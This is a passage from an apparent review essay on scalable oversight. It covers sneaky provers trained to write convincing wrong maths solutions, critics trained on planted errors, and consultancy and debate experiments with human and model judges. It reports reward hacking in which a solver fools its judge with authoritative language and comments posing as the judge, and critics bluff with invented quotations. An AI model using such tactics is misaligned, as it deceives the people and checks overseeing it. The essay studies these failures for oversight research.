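Their own example gives a reason to want that test. In the problem about library books, the faithful translation from before the training adds yesterday's 42 books to today's 126 and gets 168. The version from round 8 calculates the 42 and the 126, then gives 168 without adding them. The sneaky version from the same round has the same two steps but ends with 126. Training has removed the addition, the one line that would have shown a reader why 168 is right and 126 is wrong.

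### Rewriting a solution to expose doubts

*Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes reflect-and-rephrase, a method that rewrites solutions to draw attention to possible errors and needs no further training. A model first compares a solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the original, marking doubtful steps and pointing out likely errors. The model keeps the final answer even if the comparison suggests it is wrong, so any change in the raters' verdicts comes from the changes to the working.

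The researchers compared this with three style changes: numbered steps, formal wording and a shorter text. The table shows how the balanced score changed.

| Writer of the solutions | GSM8K, style only | GSM8K, reflect-and-rephrase | MATH500, style only | MATH500, reflect-and-rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.080 to −0.040 | +0.027 | +0.002 to +0.028 | +0.040 |
| Tulu 3.1 | −0.059 to −0.023 | +0.048 | −0.017 to −0.003 | +0.024 |
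| OLMo 2 | −0.058 to −0.015 | +0.083 | +0.020 to +0.030 | +0.061 |

Reflect-and-rephrase raised the score in all six cases. The largest gain was for Tulu's wrong GSM8K answers that had fooled the rater who saw no working. Raters caught 42.4% of these when they read the original working and 60.6% when they read the rewrite. However, the study gives three inconsistent figures for this group, of which 42.4% is the lowest, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

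The researchers conclude that the method mainly helps raters identify wrong answers, without making right ones harder to recognise. Their detailed results only partly support this. For OLMo on MATH500, most of the gain came from raters recognising more right answers, and for Llama on the same problems, raters recognised slightly fewer right answers than before.

On GSM8K, raters caught 6 to 19 percentage points fewer of the hard-to-catch errors after changes of style. Of these changes, shortening the text lowered the balanced score most for all three models. Tidying may remove the oddities that make a reader suspicious, so Kim and Lee's shorter translations may not be easier to check.

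Hedging didn't help much either. The researchers ranked solutions by the model's confidence, using three different measures, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. If the model were less confident in its flawed solutions, rewriting only some of the solutions should have worked best. In most cases, rewriting all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. Choosing one of five solutions by its length, number of steps or confidence also gave no consistent improvement.

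Reflect-and-rephrase can work because the other solutions contain information that the original lacks. It should therefore fail when all the solutions share the same mistake. If a model leaves out yesterday's library books every time, its solutions will all give 126, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The method also gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where raters did better when a stronger model had checked each claim and the rewrite included its objections.

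All these scores come from model raters. The 19 students in the study judged only original solutions, so nobody has tested the rewritten solutions on people. The results on style may not carry over to people, since students in the classroom trial found more errors when a diagram replaced ordinary text. A person who loses track of the quantities may benefit from a better layout even if a model doesn't.

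### Sneaky solutions as practice for critics

A critic is a model that reads a solution and writes objections to it. Training one requires solutions with known flaws, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could supply them as a "tampering model". They cite two earlier papers on critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Such work relies on the hypothesis that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Kirchner's team at OpenAI did not train a critic on its sneaky solutions, so it did not test the proposal on people or models.

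Others have since trained critics on planted mathematical errors. Chen and colleagues' critic gained about 7 percentage points on ProcessBench, and they also tested it on two other collections of steps marked by people. The table compares the critic before and after two rounds of play against the sneaky generator.

| Collection | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74.2% → 76.9% | 67.8% → 74.8% |
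| DeltaBench | 64.0% → 52.8% | 45.9% → 68.2% |

DeltaBench contains long solutions from models trained to reason at length. The training game made the critic worse at catching subtle flaws in these solutions. It let through 36% of the faulty steps before the game and 47% afterwards. Its average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it accepted more steps overall, both correct and faulty.

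False objections are a problem too. On PRM800K, the trained critic still rejects about a quarter of correct steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one step in 82% of correct six-step solutions. Its mistakes probably cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a rater with 45 seconds has little time to sort good objections from bad ones.

Such a critic can still help another model, which can try again. Chen and colleagues had a solver rewrite each rejected step up to five times. This raised one Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 78.0% to 83.0%, but a stronger solver's accuracy on a harder competition fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

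Juneja and colleagues report a similar benefit. Solvers guided by their step checker were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the best rival checker, averaged over five tests and four solvers. However, their published scores give a smaller gain of about 2.3 points if each test counts equally, and one of the rival's printed averages is far lower than the actual average of its five scores.

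Their checker often accepts solutions that use a theorem where its conditions don't hold, such as applying a test for alternating series to a series whose terms do not alternate. The researchers suspect that their generator was too weak to plant such errors, so the checker was never trained on them. ChatGPT made the same kind of error in its First Proof submission on random processes.

One reported success may actually be a checker's mistake. A solver reached the right answer by cancelling a common factor from a fraction whose numerator and denominator both approach zero as *x* approaches 1. The checker objected that this amounts to dividing by zero. But cancelling is a standard way to find a limit, so if the problem asked for a limit, the checker rejected a valid step.

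Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, criticise the OpenAI game for producing errors that follow similar patterns and are fairly easy to spot. In their own game, one role hides an error, a second diagnoses it, and a separate model uses the diagnosis to try to correct the solution. Under their formula, a wrong solution in the right format earns the hider about 0.99 if both the diagnosis and the correction fail, and about 0.61 if the diagnosis succeeds and leads to a correction. A right solution earns at most 0.05. The formula thus puts being wrong ahead of being convincing, as did the gated reward that worked poorly at OpenAI.

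Zou and colleagues report that their model's diagnoses were 16.8% to 31.4% more accurate than those of other models, including GPT-4o. But their model is given the correct answer, so it can detect a wrong solution by comparing the final answers and only has to work out why it is wrong. This could suit a tutor with an answer key, but a reader who needs help with an unfamiliar problem doesn't have one.

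### Do planted errors prepare a critic for real ones?

Practice on planted errors helps only if real errors are similar enough, and *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they are. The researchers put one to four errors into 20% of a model's training solutions, following each error with an exclamation and the correct step. They chose kinds of error that models tended to make and prevented the model from learning to produce them, but it did not learn to correct its own work. Finding one's own mistakes may be harder than finding another writer's, so the result doesn't rule out training separate critics.

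The length of a proof also affects how well models find flaws in it. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) changed one detail in each of a set of real proofs, such as by turning a closed interval into an open one or a plus sign into a minus. The models' success at finding the change dropped sharply as the proofs got longer, although the researchers warn that the data are noisy. A critic that does well on six-step school solutions may do much worse on a research proof.

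Newer models can find some planted flaws without special training. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each read polished but deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems about differential equations and rejected all of them. This is weak evidence because the test had only four verdicts and no correct proofs, though the models also had to identify where each proof failed.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a critic that checked attempts at open problems, where the errors arose naturally, and kept wrong solutions from being accepted on almost all of the problems. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier discussion accepted incomplete versions of the solution at seven stages, while a critic that started afresh rejected all of them. On another, the critic rejected a solution at every stage, although human referees later judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

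The critic also accepted one wrong solution, which rested on a technical claim that the cited papers did not prove. When the researchers gave this solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified how much was missing only after receiving a human solution. The referees judged the proofs themselves, so even here nobody measured whether a critic's objections help people find flaws.

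## Advisers and debaters who argue for the wrong answer

People often ask a model a question and then decide whether to accept its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this has the structure of consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides. A sneaky solution is an extreme case, because training rewarded its writer for being wrong. Experiments with consultants may therefore show how people would cope with a sneaky prover they could question, and experiments with debaters may show how they would cope if a second model argued against it.

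### A sneaky solution compared with a consultant's case

Kirchner and colleagues liken their set-up to consultancy. They also compare it to debate, because their helpful and sneaky provers try to convince the same verifier of different answers.

Sneaky solutions and consultancies still differ in ways that affect how easily they fool a judge. The table compares the OpenAI pilot with the human consultancies in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

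| | Sneaky solution | Human consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Training against a verifier | Experience of competitive debating, in most cases |
| Choice of wrong answer | The prover's | The experimenters' |
| What the reader sees | The whole problem and one solution | A question, two possible answers and quotations from a hidden story |
| Questions to the writer | None | One turn in every round |
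| Time | One minute | No fixed limit, but a small penalty for each extra round |

A sneaky prover can choose the wrong answer that is easiest to defend. In the paint problem, one false quotient leads to $100 each. A consultant told to defend $90 each would have to explain a total of $180, which doesn't buy a whole number of $50 gallons. The consultant's judge also sees the rival answer. A judge choosing between $75 and $100 can work backwards from $75 to three gallons and find that they cover the area. A rater who sees only the sneaky solution has no second answer to try.

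Asking questions should also help the judge, because a consultant asked about the false division would have to repeat it or avoid the question. But the sneaky prover has the advantage of being trained to convince, whereas most consultants in experiments with models are only instructed to be persuasive. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the prover was trained to convince a small model rather than a person.

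Michael and colleagues deducted points for each extra round instead of setting a deadline, so judges could decide whether another round was worth the deduction, which a rater with only one minute can't do. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For example, a judge who has continued twice and gives the right answer 80% would score −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42 by stopping. Another round would improve that score only if it raised the 80% to more than about 83%.

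### How many advisers are wrong

The results depend partly on the share of advisers who defend a wrong answer, which is half in most consultancy experiments. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and rejects 60% of arguments for wrong ones. The table shows how this judge would do as the share of advisers defending wrong answers changes.

| Advisers who are wrong | Judge's accuracy | Accepted answers that are false | Rejected answers that are right |
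|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 31% | 14% |
| 10% | 87% | 4.7% | 60% |
| 1% | 89.7% | 0.4% | 94% |

With 100 advisers, half of them wrong, the judge accepts 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 20 out of 65 is 31%. With ten wrong advisers, the judge accepts 81 right answers and four wrong ones. In general, if a share *w* of advisers are wrong, and the judge accepts a share *a* of right cases and rejects a share *r* of wrong ones, the false share of accepted answers is

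*w*(1 − *r*) / [*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*a*].

The judge is equally good at spotting a wrong case in every row, so a result of 31% in an experiment doesn't mean that 31% of the answers people accept from an ordinary model are false. The last column shows the downside of being careful when most advisers are right. When one adviser in ten is wrong, the judge correctly rejects six answers and wrongly rejects nine.

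The calculation assumes that wrong answers are equally easy to detect no matter how rare they are. This is doubtful, because an adviser who chooses a wrong answer by mistake is probably facing a harder question than an adviser who is assigned one at random.

### What skill does for each side

Michael and colleagues tested judges who could not check the answers themselves. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most earlier readers had got the questions wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, and all had got them right with unlimited time. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and advisers.

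Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two formats. Human advisers were better than GPT-4 at exposing an opponent's errors and at misleading a judge who heard nobody else, so the researchers concluded that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

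This comparison has only two levels of skill, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. Consultancy also started later than debate, in June 2023, four months after the debates began. Judges had more practice by then, so any effect of practice should have favored consultancy.

The causes of the judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and greater skill would make this more common. Judges also ended a third of the mistaken debates too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds. These judges had no deadline, so removing the time limit would not necessarily make OpenAI's raters check everything.

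*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested more levels of skill, again with stories hidden from the judges. Khan and his colleagues had models produce several candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive. As they selected more strongly for persuasiveness, model judges became less accurate with consultants and more accurate with debaters.

The result for consultants depends partly on the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge with that rate of agreement must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. A less agreeable judge might have rejected more of them.

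Training the sneaky prover also makes one side more persuasive, and nobody argues against its solutions. Human accuracy fell over the pilot's rounds, which is consistent with these results, but the pilot is too weak to add much support.

### Is it fair to make an adviser defend a falsehood?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, discuss an objection they attribute to Roger (2024). If experimenters force a consultant to defend an answer it would not have given, consultancy looks worse than it would in practice, and debate looks better by comparison. The alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

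Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, agree that an adviser who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat. To study open consultancy, they selected the dialogues in which a model happened to defend the answer it gave when asked directly. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model had chosen the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored the same.

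The judges did tend to agree with the consultant, about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. They also caught fewer wrong answers than in ordinary consultancy. Kenton and his co-authors suspect that this is because the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. The calculation above doesn't account for this difficulty. If one adviser in ten is wrong but the judge rejects only 30% of the wrong cases instead of 60%, about 8% of accepted answers are false, not 5%.

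Forced advocacy may also make a consultant easier to resist. Developers had trained all the models in this study to be honest, among other things, and that may have weakened their arguments for wrong answers. So the objection is right about how often advisers are wrong, but it doesn't follow that each argument for a wrong answer is more persuasive than it would be in practice.

The right version to use depends on the danger. Michael and colleagues chose forced advocacy as a worst case, to represent a model that has learned to sound right without being right. The sneaky prover is close to that worst case, and because its training rewards convincing arguments, it avoids the problem of feeble ones. The helpful prover is supposed to be right, so its mistakes are more like those of an open consultant.

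### Debate about school mathematics

The case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In experiments where the judge can't see the story being debated, an opponent can refute a lie by quoting the story. In mathematics, the judge already has the whole problem, so an opponent can only point out something the judge could have checked anyway.

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and his team used GSM8K as one of five text-only tasks in which they hid nothing from the judge. They turned the problems into choices between two answers and used 128 questions per task. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, with three rounds of argument. Four models acted as judges, and the team compared their accuracy with how accurate the same models were when answering alone.

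| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, five tasks combined |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy, but that means little if the judge does no better after a debate than before it. The weakest judge may have been unable to use the arguments, and the strongest was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments could add little. The middle two judges are the best test of whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, and they gained little or nothing from debate. Cutting the argument from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

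These models are now far behind the best, and the combined figures don't show the results for mathematics alone. One finding is still relevant to sneaky solutions. When one debater defended the answer it believed and another had to oppose it, judges rejected wrong answers much more often than in open consultancy. They also accepted fewer right answers, but this loss was smaller than the gain on wrong ones.

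### A critic who may agree

An opponent who must always object has to invent faults in correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement. A model solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The first version of the study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles.

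Because some solvers were right much more often than others, the researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 for a verdict is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right, and the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. A judge who accepted every solution from a solver with 60.8% accuracy would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

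Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions more often. The researchers think accepting a wrong solution is the more important error to reduce in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good solution only withholds a reward.

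In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added 721 to 745 olympiad-level mathematics problems for each of three pairs. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 after reading the solution alone, the solution with further arguments from its writer, the solution with one critique, and a full debate.

| Solver and critic / judge | Solution alone | More from the writer | One critique | Full debate |
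|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The researchers count the top two pairs as successes for debate because a full debate beats open consultancy. The gains in plain accuracy are 2.5 and 5.0 percentage points. But all three judges did worse when the writer could argue further than when they read only the solution. A person who receives a worked solution is in the same position as a judge in the "solution alone" column, and compared with that column, only the largest Qwen pair improved. The gains from one critique were much larger on code and puzzles, where the three most capable pairs rose by 0.14 to 0.19.

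Elasky and his co-authors read the transcripts and found that the extra advocacy led judges to agree with wrong solutions, even though the writer believed its own answer. This gives people checking homework or a proof a reason to be careful about asking the writer for reassurance, although the result comes from models and may not apply to people who ask specific questions.

Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Even the more successful judges relied heavily on the critic. With the largest Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic is probably wrong more often on harder problems, which would explain some of this drop, but the researchers suspect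 that the judges were mostly approving whatever the critic decided.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, commented that the setup is a grader with some help, not a debate between adversaries. He also worried that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects about equally often. The researchers accepted his description and rechecked their results with Youden's J, which adds a judge's accuracy on right solutions to the same judge's accuracy on wrong ones and subtracts 1. A judge who guesses scores zero, regardless of how often they accept or reject. The five reported gains remained significant under this measure.

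His objection about adversaries matters more for sneaky solutions. A test with an honest critic shows whether a judge can use good advice, but not what happens when the writer, the critic or both have learned to win.

### Training the writer against an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train both sides. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read the question, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

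Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and wrote comments posing as the judge. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept most of its accuracy.

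| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or 45%, of the accuracy that the answer key would have added. This gain is only about two percentage points, and it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when the peak has passed, so they can't choose the best moment to stop.

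Because the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, it stopped conceding that solutions were right, even when instructed to be honest. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised longer ones. When they weakened the judge by forbidding it to reason before deciding, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations, accusing the solver of misreading the question and putting its claims in capitals. Letting the solver reply made this weak judge more accurate.

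The team also tried two remedies without a critic. In a preliminary test, showing the judge two solutions at once led the solver to exploit the judge sooner, because the judge preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the exploitation. The failure of both remedies suggests that a critic adds something beyond making solutions easier to compare or follow.

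In another test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers while a critic opposed it. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to giving a sneaky prover an opponent. At first, the solver followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, as in one response that included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly.

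The result is encouraging, but the solver earned its reward for convincing the judge and gained nothing by being wrong. The easiest way to convince a fairly good judge was to be right. OpenAI's sneaky prover could not succeed by being right, because it earned positive rewards only for wrong answers. The solver also returned to correct answers when it had no critic, so the reward changed its behaviour, not the critic.

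Kenton and colleagues (2026) contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B on school competition problems from the MATH collection, with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to get correct solutions rejected by raising spurious objections, so the judge became less reliable. Kenton's team suggest that the task was too easy, because the solver, critic and judge could already do most of it before training. Wells and colleagues had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), and Kenton's team think this was meant to compensate for the task being easy.

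The difference may also come from how each team restrained the critic. Kenton's team say that a critic will probably exploit the judge unless something prevents it, and their word limit was one such measure. Neither result shows that an opponent reliably helps or harms the judge. A solver can become more accurate while the judge becomes worse at marking its work, which matters to a reader who has to assess one particular solution.

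### People judging scientific claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a trial in which people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In debates, two copies of the model defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

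| Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the small fall in consultancy was not. The trial analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy.

The debate group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it was not clearly better than guessing. The 9-point gap between the debate and consultancy groups, which had 92 and 80 people, could also easily be due to chance. The debate group had started well below 50%, and people who are mostly wrong can improve simply by becoming less sure. The trial shows that debate can move people away from a mistaken belief, but it is weaker evidence that debate leads them to the truth.

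Confidence was somewhat informative. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 74% were right. Combining individual verdicts also helped, with the accuracy of confidence-weighted votes rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Panko's groups of spreadsheet inspectors had also gained from pooling what their members had found individually, rather than from finding more together.

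Model judges did not respond in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. These models already answered many of the questions correctly, so debate had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn. The contrast is a reason not to assume that results from model judges in mathematics would hold for people, in either direction.

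### Letting advisers change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that asking advisers to win is the wrong approach. In their method, two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judges the result. If the advisers agree, the judge usually only has to confirm their answer.

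On three sets of expert-level questions, this method led the judge to the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate. One of the two initial answers was right by design, so picking one at random would give 50%, and debate therefore gave this judge no useful help in choosing.

The improvement depends on advisers conceding when they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers generally reason in good faith, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they don't. Their analysis suggests that the collaborative method may be more vulnerable. That method's accuracy is roughly the chance that the advisers agree on the right answer, plus the chance that they don't agree and the judge then picks correctly.

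These invented figures show what one deceptive adviser could do to a judge who can only guess between two conflicting answers.

| Advisers | Agree on the right answer | Agree on the wrong answer | Do not agree | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, may change | 50% | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| One deceptive, may change | 0% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Any pair in a debate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

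Under the collaborative method, a deceptive adviser never accepts the right answer but sometimes persuades the honest adviser to abandon it, and the judge then hears no objection. In a debate, the honest adviser has to keep objecting. The collaborative method would therefore work poorly with a sneaky prover, and it seems better suited to models that make honest mistakes.

### Giving a sneaky solution an opponent

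None of these debate experiments used human judges on a mathematics task. Michael and colleagues had people judge questions about stories, and the 2026 trial had them judge scientific claims. The experiments by Elasky, both teams led by Kenton, and Wells and colleagues included mathematics but used models as judges. OpenAI's pilot had human raters and trained sneaky solutions, but no opponent. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested trained sneaky solutions on a human or model judge with an opponent present.

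The paint solution shows why an opponent might help. A useful objection could be as short as "1,150 ÷ 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough." A rater can confirm this by multiplying 3 by 400, and no longer has to decide which of five steps to check. The wrong answer is easier to refute than to defend, and the same would be true of Shawna's age, where the opponent need only quote the words "three times as old".

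A false objection could be just as short. In the problem about the animals in a container, the frog weighs 10 pounds less than the snake. An opponent could insist that the snake therefore weighs 40 pounds, a mistake a hurried reader is likely to make anyway, and a rater might then reject a correct solution. In the 2026 training experiment, critics bluffed and a weak judge often believed them, which suggests that an opponent rewarded for every rejection would learn to make such objections.

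Time pressure makes this worse because the rater also has to read the critique. At 300 words a minute, a 150-word critique takes 30 seconds, which leaves half of the pilot's one minute for the problem and solution. A 20-word critique takes four seconds. That would be long enough to point out a false quotient or a misread phrase, but some flaws take longer to explain, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) worry that even 150 words may be too few for a subtle error.

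A trial could settle much of this with materials that already exist. Researchers could give raters equal numbers of correct and sneaky solutions in random order, and show a short critique with each solution to only some of the raters. The critics would have to object to correct solutions as well, so that researchers could count how often raters wrongly reject them. The trial would also need a group that gets a few extra seconds but no critique, to test whether raters who see critiques do better only because they have more time.
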